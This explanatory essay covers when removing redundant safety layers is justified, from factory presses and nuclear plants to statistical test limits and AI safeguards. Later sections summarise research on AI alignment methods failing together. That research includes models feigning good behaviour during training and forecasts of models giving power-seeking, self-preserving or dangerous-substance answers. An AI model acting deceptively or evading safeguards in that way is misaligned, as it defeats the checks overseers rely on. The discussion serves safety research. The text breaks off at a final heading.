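# Removing redundancy and safety layers when tests or threats look minor: weapons, engineering and AI systems

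## What counts as removing a safety layer, and why designers do it

A safety layer is a device, rule, margin or human check meant to prevent or limit harm when something else goes wrong. Engineers build them into aircraft, warships, reactors, cars and factory machines, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) put similar ones around their models. People sometimes remove a layer, usually because tests went well or because the danger it guards against has seldom appeared. Some of these removals saved money and weight with no known harm, while others preceded disasters. A small invented example introduces the terms needed to tell them apart.

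Suppose a factory press stamps brackets out of sheet steel. The operator lays a blank under the ram and starts the stroke by pushing two buttons, set too far apart to press with one hand. A light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams across the opening, stops the ram if anything breaks a beam during the stroke. The press has run for six years and the curtain has never tripped. The plant engineer wants to remove it because it costs money to maintain and slows the loading of large blanks.

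The buttons and the curtain are both safety layers, but they work differently, and only the curtain protects a colleague who reaches in from the side. Defence in depth means using several different layers, each meant to catch what the others miss. Redundancy is a narrower idea. It means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function continues if one fails. Inside the curtain's control box, for instance, two relays can each cut the power to the ram, so if one sticks, the other can still cut it.

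A safety margin is the distance between what a system is expected to face in use and what it can withstand. Suppose a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the ram needs 0.2 seconds to stop. The hand travels 40 centimetres before the ram stops, so a curtain mounted 50 centimetres from the die leaves 10 centimetres of margin. A demand is an occasion when a layer is needed, whether or not anyone notices. In this example, it is a hand entering the opening while the ram is coming down. If the buttons and the curtain both act through one electronic controller, a fault in that controller can disable them together. This is a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail at once for the same reason.

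Nuclear engineers have developed these ideas in the most detail. The IAEA, the intergovernmental nuclear agency, describes five levels of defence in depth for a reactor, from preventing abnormal operation to limiting radiological harm after a large release, and considers it necessary that each level be effective independently of the others. The 2011 accident at Fukushima is the standard example of why independence matters. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's engineered systems coped remarkably well with loads far beyond their design basis, but the tsunami caused an overwhelming common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. The usual rule of designing for any single failure was inadequate against this. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection is lost by removing one. The loss is small if the layer would have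 failed together with another that remains, but it may be nearly total if the layer was the only independent one.

### Five acts that are easily confused

Removing a layer, in the strict sense, means taking out something the system had. For example, if an engineer removes the light curtain from a press, the press's known safety record dates from when the curtain was still in place.

A press that never had a safety layer can be in the same physical state as one whose layer was removed, but the two cases call for different comparisons. British law requires employers to bring risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The workplace regulator, HSE, tells its inspectors to compare options for an existing plant with the plant as it stands. A plant still under construction has no such baseline, so inspectors start from an option known to be practicable, such as existing good practice. HSE also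 accepts that a measure may be reasonable on a new plant but unreasonable on an old one, because retrofitting costs more. An old press may therefore lack a curtain only because of the cost of retrofitting, so its absence isn't evidence that anyone judged the curtain superfluous.

People who switch a layer off briefly, to clear a jam or adjust a tool, tend to argue that little can happen in ten minutes. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, does not generally accept a short duration as sufficient justification. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), it expects operators who disconnect a safety system to monitor the plant and check that their assumptions still hold. Temporary arrangements can also become permanent as people gradually come to accept them, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance. For *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*,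 a survey of 2020 to 2022, the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) asked 839 people, most of them safety professionals, how often protective devices on machinery are defeated. On average, they estimated that someone had defeated a device temporarily on 17.2 per cent of machines and permanently on 10 per cent.

Replacing a safety layer means putting another in its place or eliminating the hazard it guarded against. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it, and gives the example of switching to non-flammable hydraulic fluid. The new arrangement may not cover every situation the old layer did. A robot that loads a press keeps the operator's hands out of it during production, but a fitter clearing a jam still has to reach in.

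Loosening the threshold at which a layer acts is the hardest of the five kinds of removal to see from outside, because the layer stays installed and switched on and still appears on the parts list. Suppose the engineer sets the curtain to ignore any interruption shorter than 0.05 seconds, so that flying scrap no longer stops the press. In that time a hand moves another 10 centimetres, which uses up the entire margin.

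Published figures often count switching off a safety device and removing it together. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) counted a device as bypassed whether someone had bridged it electrically or taken it off.

### The observations offered as grounds

Designers who propose removing a layer usually give one of four reasons: the threat is rare, the tests went well, the layer has never acted, or it acts too often on false alarms. Each reason can be true and still leave open whether the layer is safe to remove.

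How rare an event appears depends on the length of the record and the conditions that produced it. Six years of records from one experienced operator are a weak guide to the risk on a night shift of agency staff. Severity also matters, and HSE makes the treatment of an unlikely but foreseeable event, such as an earthquake, depend on its consequences. HSE also notes that the greatest uncertainties generally concern the less likely events with the worse consequences, so estimates of rarity are likely to be least reliable where an error would do the most harm. When the threat is a person, the safety layer may be the reason incidents are rare, as when an alarm deters burglars.

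Passed tests provide little evidence about a safety layer unless they included demands on it. A manufacturer could run the press without its curtain for 10,000 strokes and record no injury, but if nobody pushed a dummy hand under the ram, the strokes provide evidence about the quality of the brackets but hardly any about the need for the curtain. Even well-chosen tests give only a loose upper bound on a small failure rate unless there are a great many of them.

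A safety layer may never have acted for several reasons. Perhaps no one ever reached in, or perhaps the two buttons prevented every slip before a hand reached the light curtain. Or the curtain may have stopped working in its second year, and a hand or two went in and came out unharmed by luck. The IAEA counts a component as failed from the moment it becomes unable to function, whether or not it is needed, and warns that a backup's failure may stay hidden until the backup is tested or needed. Poking a rod through the beams every morning would rule out the third explanation but would not distinguish between the first two. That difference matters because a plant that relies on the buttons to prevent every slip will need the curtain when the buttons fail.

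A light curtain that stops a press forty times a shift because of scrap wastes output and irritates the operator. But the stoppages don't show how often a hand is in the way, or how many hands the curtain would catch. DGUV's survey suggests that frequent false alarms are at least as good a reason to replace a safety layer with a better one as to remove it. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and fault clearance as the work for which people defeat protective devices (63.3 per cent), followed by setting up (52.1 per cent) and repair (51.1 per cent). In all of these jobs, somebody needs to watch the machine move. Asked what would prevent people from defeating the devices, 72.4 per cent chose "intelligent" devices, such as cameras that can distinguish a person from machinery.

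### The designer's case

The engineer still has good reasons to want the curtain removed. HSE counts installation, operation, maintenance and lost output among the costs of a safety measure, and gives the example of a new guard that makes a machine less efficient. In an aircraft, a layer adds weight to every flight. Alarms and checklists take the crew's attention from other tasks. Some layers also create new dangers, for example by activating when nothing is wrong. HSE holds that a measure should not be introduced if its own risks, when properly controlled, exceed those it would prevent.

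In *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether a mine had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road, the English Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a precaution when the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has set no formula for deciding what is grossly disproportionate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) repeats a suggestion by John Locke, a former head of HSE, that the ratio of costs to safety benefits might go up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested it might range from about two where the risk is low to around ten where it is higher.

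For the press, let *p* be the yearly chance of an injury that only the curtain would prevent, *H* the money value placed on that injury, and *C* the yearly cost of the curtain. On Locke's suggestion, the engineer can argue for doing without the curtain if *C* is more than 3 × *p* × *H*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *H* is £500,000, the curtain prevents £500 of harm a year. If it costs £2,000 a year, the ratio is four, and the engineer can argue for doing without it. But if *p* is really 1 in 250, the curtain prevents £2,000 of harm a year, the ratio falls to one, and it has to stay. The calculation is sound, but the engineer doesn't know *p*, and six years without an incident are almost equally likely at either value. ONR also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as sufficient by itself.

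Keeping every layer forever is not the answer either. Safety researchers have begun to write about "safety clutter", meaning procedures, paperwork and roles that people keep in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. A position paper from RMIT University in Australia cites the safety scholar Sidney Dekker's argument that in many fields, more procedures have not brought matching gains in safety. CSRA, a construction-safety group at the University of Colorado, complains that "we never seem to take anything away" and plans field experiments to measure what happens when firms remove things. This literature is mostly about paperwork and procedures, so applying it to interlocks and fire extinguishers would be a stretch. But the proposed method is right for both, because researchers would observe work with the layer removed.

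The strongest argument for letting designers remove a safety layer seems to be that operators may otherwise disable it themselves. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, traces most tampering to protective devices that do not suit the way people have to operate the machine, and that operators come to see as harassment. About half of DGUV's respondents (50.7 per cent) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a device. If a rule forbids every official removal, people may disable devices unofficially, without analysis or replacement, while their colleagues still believe the devices work.

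HSE's guidance allows firms to relax their controls when circumstances change, provided that the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's note for inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, was stricter and called relaxation exceptional. Its two examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. Both are changes in the danger itself, and a record without incidents is not such a change. HSE has since withdrawn the note and is now reviewing its ALARP guidelines, which date from 2001.

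### Four questions, and the cases nobody writes up

A removal is easier to judge once four things about it are known. Call them the case questions:

1. What did the layer guard against?
2. What observation justified removing it?
3. Did that observation measure the system without the layer?
4. What replaced it?

The curtain guarded against a hand under a moving ram, especially the hand of someone other than the operator. The engineer observes that it has not tripped in six years, and nothing will replace it. If the curtain was working throughout and nobody behaved differently because it was there, those six years would have gone the same way without it, so the record is evidence about the press without a curtain, though only six years' worth. If the curtain had tripped even once on a hand, the clean injury record would have been partly due to the curtain and would not have been a reason to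 remove it. Much therefore depends on whether the plant logged trips as well as injuries.

The case questions can be applied to one removal at a time, but adding up the answers across famous cases is misleading because most published cases ended badly. Suppose 1,000 plants remove the safety curtain from their presses and 10 later have an accident as a result. Investigators report on all 10, while a trade magazine mentions two of the 990 plants where nothing happened. A reader who collects every published case will find 12 cases, including 10 disasters, and may conclude that such removals fail five times in six, when the true rate is one in a hundred. Accident reports are worth reading because they can show in detail how a removal led to harm, but they can't show how often removals fail, since most removals that cause no accident go unreported.

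The German survey tries to supply the missing count for machine guards. It estimates that 27.2 per cent of machines run with a defeated device some or all of the time. About half the respondents knew of an accident or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) that resulted from a defeated device. Hofmann reports that safety experts attribute about a quarter of accidents on stationary machines solely to disabled devices. Taken at face value, that share and the 27.2 per cent would mean that a machine with a defeated device has roughly twice the accident rate of one without.

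Neither figure should be taken at face value, because both are impressions. DGUV recruited its respondents at safety fairs and seminars, through trade journals and through social media advertising, and people with an experience to report may be more likely to answer. The trend is also unclear. According to DGUV, about 1,000 experts in 2006 put the share of affected machines at 37 per cent or more, but the later survey report describes that result as a share of the protective devices on metalworking machines, which is a different quantity.

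## What probability theory says about test records and backup layers

The engineer with the light curtain has six years without an accident and wants to know the yearly chance of an injury. Probability theory can use an accident-free record to set an upper limit on that chance, but the limit is high when the record is short. It can also separate a backup's contribution to the record from that of the rest of the system.

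### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial of a device fails with the same probability *p*, and that no trial affects another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run takes a great deal of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run has exactly that chance:

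(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on a device's failure rate after n trials without a failure. A device with a true failure rate above that bound had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. The bound is 1 in 100 after 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000. The true rate may lie anywhere below the bound, including at zero.

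Six years are too few for the approximation, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 39 per cent a year for the press. The engineer was weighing rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 250 a year, both far below that bound. The chance of six clean years is 99.4 per cent at the first rate and 97.6 per cent at the second.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applies the same equation to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

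That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. The relative error of a count of *x* events is about 1.96/√*x*, so a tester would have to count 96 deaths to estimate a rate of that size to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety against deaths. Injuries are about seventy times as common, so a few million miles give some evidence about their rate. Researchers can also compare the crash rates of driverless fleets now in service with those of human drivers.

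### Failure rates too low to test

A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even this rate leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing by test that the requirement is met takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine.

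Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar answer by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no view at all, the chance that a program runs for a further *t* hours, after *t*₀ hours without failure, is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first see a billion, unless some earlier belief makes up the difference. Nearly all of the observer's confidence would then come from that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must in effect have believed in the million before the test began.

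Such a belief could come from the developer's track record, but that is also weak evidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and the observer again starts with no view, the next project's expected chance of success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, since the new project is never quite like the old ones.

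Finding and fixing faults during testing raises reliability, but with diminishing returns. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same period, so testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing removes the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years or so of running.

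In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test software against a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. This requirement implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from six programs whose failure rates earlier researchers had recorded after each repair. For one program, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

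The one exception is a system that rarely receives inputs. If an input arrives only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because systems that rarely receive inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check each answer.

Some systems may still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from many copies in long use, so nobody could have had it before the switches went into service. A designer who removes a backup because tests went well is usually predicting the system's reliability from much less evidence.

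One practical response is to assume less reliability from any single component. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check that figure by running 30,000 demands without a failure, and designers then rely on separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the protection. The combined system may be far safer than any test could show, provided that the layers do not fail together.

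### Testing with the backup still in place

When a primary layer has a backup, harm occurs only if both fail. Its probability per demand is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability that the primary layer fails and *q* is the probability that the backup misses that failure. If the primary layer fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and an independent backup misses 1 failure in 100, harm occurs on 1 demand in 100,000. If the backup misses 1 failure in 5 because the two layers share causes of failure, harm occurs on 1 demand in 5,000.

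| Arrangement | Harm per demand | Chance of no harm in 300 demands | Clean demands needed to show the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary layer with independent backup | 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 300,000 |
| Primary layer with backup that shares causes | 1 in 5,000 | 94.2% | 15,000 |
| Primary layer alone | 1 in 1,000 | 74.1% | 3,000 |

Removing the backup multiplies the risk by 1/*q*, a hundredfold increase in the first case and a fivefold increase in the second. A designer who removes the independent backup and runs 300 trials as a check still has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no harm. Clean trials without the backup are at least the right kind of evidence, but 300 are far too few to rule out a risk of this size.

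Trials without harm while the backup is in place put an upper bound on *p* × *q*, but the risk after removal is *p* alone. Suppose a plant records 300,000 demands and no harm, so that *p* × *q* is probably below 1 in 100,000. That record fits a primary layer that fails once in 1,000 demands with a backup that misses 1 failure in 100, but it fits equally well a primary layer that fails once in 10 demands with a backup that misses 1 failure in 10,000. Removing the backup would lead to harm about once in 1,000 demands in the first case and once in 10 in the second, even though the two accident records are identical.

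Operators could distinguish the two plants by logging how often the backup acted. Over 3,000 demands, the primary layer should fail about three times at the first plant and about 300 times at the second, though harm would be unlikely at either. Activation logs are therefore much more useful than accident records for deciding whether to remove a backup, and they accumulate much faster. As with the light curtain, a log with no activations counts as evidence only if somebody has tested the backup.

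Self-driving test cars raise the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always put a trained operator behind the wheel, ready to take over. The car's crash record therefore reflects the software and the operator together. After each intervention, developers try to work out what the car would have done on its own, but the resulting estimate of the software's safety is only as accurate as those reconstructions. If nobody investigates what a backup is correcting, it can hide a fault for years. Hardware interlocks did this on a radiotherapy machine before its makers left them out of the successor, the Therac-25.

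### Why independence is hard to secure

The difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000 came entirely from *q*. Engineers can lower *q* for physical faults by giving each component its own housing, power supply and shielding. Design mistakes are harder to separate, because two identical computers running the same faulty program will go wrong on the same input. Engineers therefore proposed writing the program several times.

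In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs and takes the majority. With three versions, the system still gives the right output if only one is wrong. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second for an hour. If the versions fail independently, the calculated chance of a system failure in that hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

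In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 separately written versions of one program failed independently. Across a million inputs, the versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. They failed together much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

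Programmers need not copy each other for this to happen. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply harder than others, so the failure of one version is a sign that the input is hard, which makes the failure of the next version more likely. Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that each version fails on 7 per cent of the hard inputs, and that no version fails on the easy ones. The average failure rate is then 0.0007, as in the experiment. Independence would put the chance of two versions failing together at 0.0007², or about 1 in 2 million. The true chance is 0.01 × 0.07², or about 1 in 20,000, which is a hundred times as high. In general, if θ is the chance that a version fails on a given input, the chance of a double failure is

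(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term disappears only if all inputs are equally hard.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of misstating what the two had done. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding. Littlewood and Strigini interpret the experiments as showing that diversity improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

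Experiments of this kind can reveal dependence only when joint failures are frequent enough to observe. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then underestimate the chance of a joint failure by a factor of several hundred. A clean test record is therefore no better as proof of independence than as proof of a very low failure rate.

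### Shared errors in language models

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that people have begun to experiment with the old method of writing many versions of a program from one specification, now that language models can generate each version cheaply. Developers also use one model to check another's work. Both arrangements help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

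Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60 per cent, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On Hugging Face it was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

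When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from one company or shared an architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when their makers and architectures differed. A developer who replaces two mediocre checkers with two good ones will therefore see fewer errors overall, but when both are wrong, they will more often make the same error, which a vote or a comparison cannot catch.

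Kim and colleagues saw the effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model picked at random. Around 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Part of that gap is presumably legitimate, since good screeners should agree about weak applicants, so the leaderboard results are cleaner evidence. Those results come from exam-style questions and from models available by early 2025. They do not directly measure the chance that a second model misses a dangerous output that the first has missed.

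Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the methods developers use to make AI systems behave safely would fail together. They start with ten methods that each fail with probability 1 in 10, where harm requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the total risk is 1 in 10 billion. If the methods always fail together, the total risk is 1 in 10, and nine of them add no protection.

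To see where real methods fall between those extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods shared almost all their weaknesses. In one, human raters reward good answers during training. In another, an AI system rates answers by written rules, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model's abilities outgrow its supervisor's, if a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. These three are also the cheapest of the seven to apply.

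Other combinations looked better, and Dung and Mai suggest pairing AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that was only pretending to behave well. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity behind a behaviour, might fail against such a model but works under most of the conditions that make debate fail. Both could still fail if a model applies its training to new situations in dangerous ways, and it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

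Dung and Mai's comparison rests on argument, and they call it exploratory. They count two methods as sharing a weakness if one condition gives both a non-negligible chance of failing. A shared weakness in this sense does not establish how often the methods would fail together. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for different reasons. Their analysis is a reason to doubt any estimate made by multiplying these methods' failure rates, but it provides no figure to use instead.

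### When an extra layer makes things worse

Adding a redundant layer can make a system less safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. A safety device is one more part that can contribute to these combinations. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where engineers added zirconium plates as a safety measure late in the design. A plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

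Scott Sagan, a political scientist, asked in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) whether more guards make a nuclear site more secure. His first worry is common failure, which with guards includes treachery. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a thief, and one insider is enough for a theft, having ten guards raises the chance of at least one insider to about 1 in 100. His second worry is shirking, where each person relaxes because others are on duty. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 90 per cent of defects, but two inspectors who rely on each other each catch 60 per cent. Even if their misses are independent, together they miss 16 per cent of defects (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10 per cent for the single inspector. His third worry is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel better protected.

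In *When Failure Is an Option* (2009), John Downer, who studies how regulators judge technology, treats redundancy as an argument for reliability. He observes that aircraft makers cannot test a whole system to the required level, but can test one engine or one computer to a modest level and multiply the failure rates. This lets them claim a reliability that no test could show directly. But the multiplication is valid only if the units fail independently, and nobody can test that to the required level either. Volcanic ash once stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over Indonesia. Multiplying the failure rates of single engines would have made this seem almost impossible.

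Whether a layer does more good than harm comes down to a short inequality. Let *A* be the number of accidents a year without the layer, *e* the share of them that it prevents, and *c* the number of accidents a year that it causes. With the layer in place there are *A*(1 − *e*) + *c* accidents. The layer makes the system safer if that is less than *A*, which simplifies to

*c* < *e* × *A*

In words, the layer must prevent more accidents than it causes. If the accidents differ in severity, each must be weighted by its severity. This is the same condition as HSE's rule, mentioned earlier, against measures whose own risks exceed those they would prevent.

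Overcompensation means that people take more risks because the layer is there. If this raises demands on the layer by a factor *k*, the condition becomes *k* × *A*(1 − *e*) + *c* < *A*. A layer that causes no accidents itself still helps as long as *k* is below 1/(1 − *e*), so Sagan's objection matters more for weaker layers. The independent backup in the table misses 1 failure in 100, so demands would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel its benefit. The backup with shared causes misses 1 in 5, so a fivefold increase would be enough. A layer that catches only 20 per cent of accidents becomes harmful once demands rise by more than a quarter.

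Defenders of redundancy can partly answer each of these objections. Perrow's objection applies most strongly to layers built into the system they protect. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, which limits new interactions and makes the layer easier to assess. Managers can reduce shirking by having inspectors work without seeing each other's results and by planting known defects to measure what each inspector catches. Downer objects to the reliability figure claimed for a redundant system, but a plane with four engines may be much safer than a plane with one even if that figure is wrong.

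Removing a layer also differs from declining to add one. People used to a backup may keep taking the same risks for some time after it is gone, so *k* stays high while the protection drops to zero. Anyone who cites Sagan to justify a removal has to show that behaviour will change back, and how quickly. The inequality is hard to settle from records because accidents caused by a layer and accidents prevented by it are both rare. Ten years in which a layer caused no accident leave a 95 per cent upper bound on *c* of about 0.3 a year, which for most layers would far exceed any plausible benefit.

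### Changing conditions and adaptive opponents

The rule of three holds only if every trial has the same failure probability and the trials resemble what comes afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. In the invented program, 1 per cent of inputs are hard. If a new customer's work contains 10 per cent, the same code fails ten times as often, and the rate of double failures also rises tenfold.

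An opponent makes matters worse by looking for the hard inputs. One who submits only hard inputs will defeat a single version 7 per cent of the time and two versions together about once in 200 attempts, compared with 1 input in 20,000 in ordinary use. An opponent who finds an input that defeats both layers every time can reuse it, and from then on *q* is effectively 1. Averages from normal use are a poor guide to failure rates under attack, even when they cover millions of inputs.

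The rule of three also applies to persistent attackers. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who made only 300 attempts on the same defence would see them all fail about three times out of four, and would call the defence sound.

A guard may also be why attacks are rare, as when an alarm deters burglars. A low count of attacks is therefore good evidence for removing the guard only if attackers have another reason to stay away, for example because what they wanted to steal is gone.

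### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers of language models face all these problems at once, because a model may be tested on a few thousand queries and then answer billions a day. The rule of three limits what simple sampling can show. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in *n*, a sample of *n* will almost always contain no example, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

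Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found a partial way around this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth try. They therefore estimated the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, this probability can show how close a query came to producing the behaviour even when the test recorded no failure.

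The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries, which carry much of the risk. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

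The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Risk can grow quickly along this line. Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. If *p* is the probability of success, −ln *p* has halved from 13.8 to 6.9, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then succeed about 3 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 18 per cent.

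Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the single worst query, the share was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more worrying error in a safety forecast, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers in multiple-choice questions, with an average absolute error of 0.05 in the worst-case probability.

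A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look, but it is rather loose grounds for dropping a safeguard. Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation to work out. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Because the forecast line depends on ten queries, an unlucky test set can change its slope.

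The largest forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test set, far short of billions of queries. Jones and colleagues believe the trend would hold at larger scales but could not check. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore addresses scale but not changed conditions or adaptive opponents. Removing a safeguard also changes the conditions, so a developer who does this would have to sample again without it.

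Later work has tried to estimate or produce rare outputs more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of an individual rare event by sampling in the model's internal activity, and suggests using the results in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for deliberately generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study it without waiting for it to appear. Even for behaviours as simple as a fixed pattern of text, no method tested was both efficient and faithful to what the model would really have produced.

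## Experiments on how people judge near misses

An activation log helps only if its readers draw the right conclusion. Suppose the log records that the light curtain once stopped the ram while a hand was in the opening. The plant engineer could take this as proof that the press is well protected, or as a warning that the buttons don't keep hands out. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such events, using invented space missions, hurricanes and medical operations. In most of their experiments, people treated a lucky escape as a success, and some then took more risk.

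Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term near miss to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that someone averted by a last-minute effort. A light curtain that stops a press's ram has done its job, so it falls outside that definition. Their results apply more directly to a case where the curtain had stopped working and a hand went in but came out unharmed. People may well interpret a backup's activation the same way, but that is an extrapolation.

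### Judging a decision by its outcome

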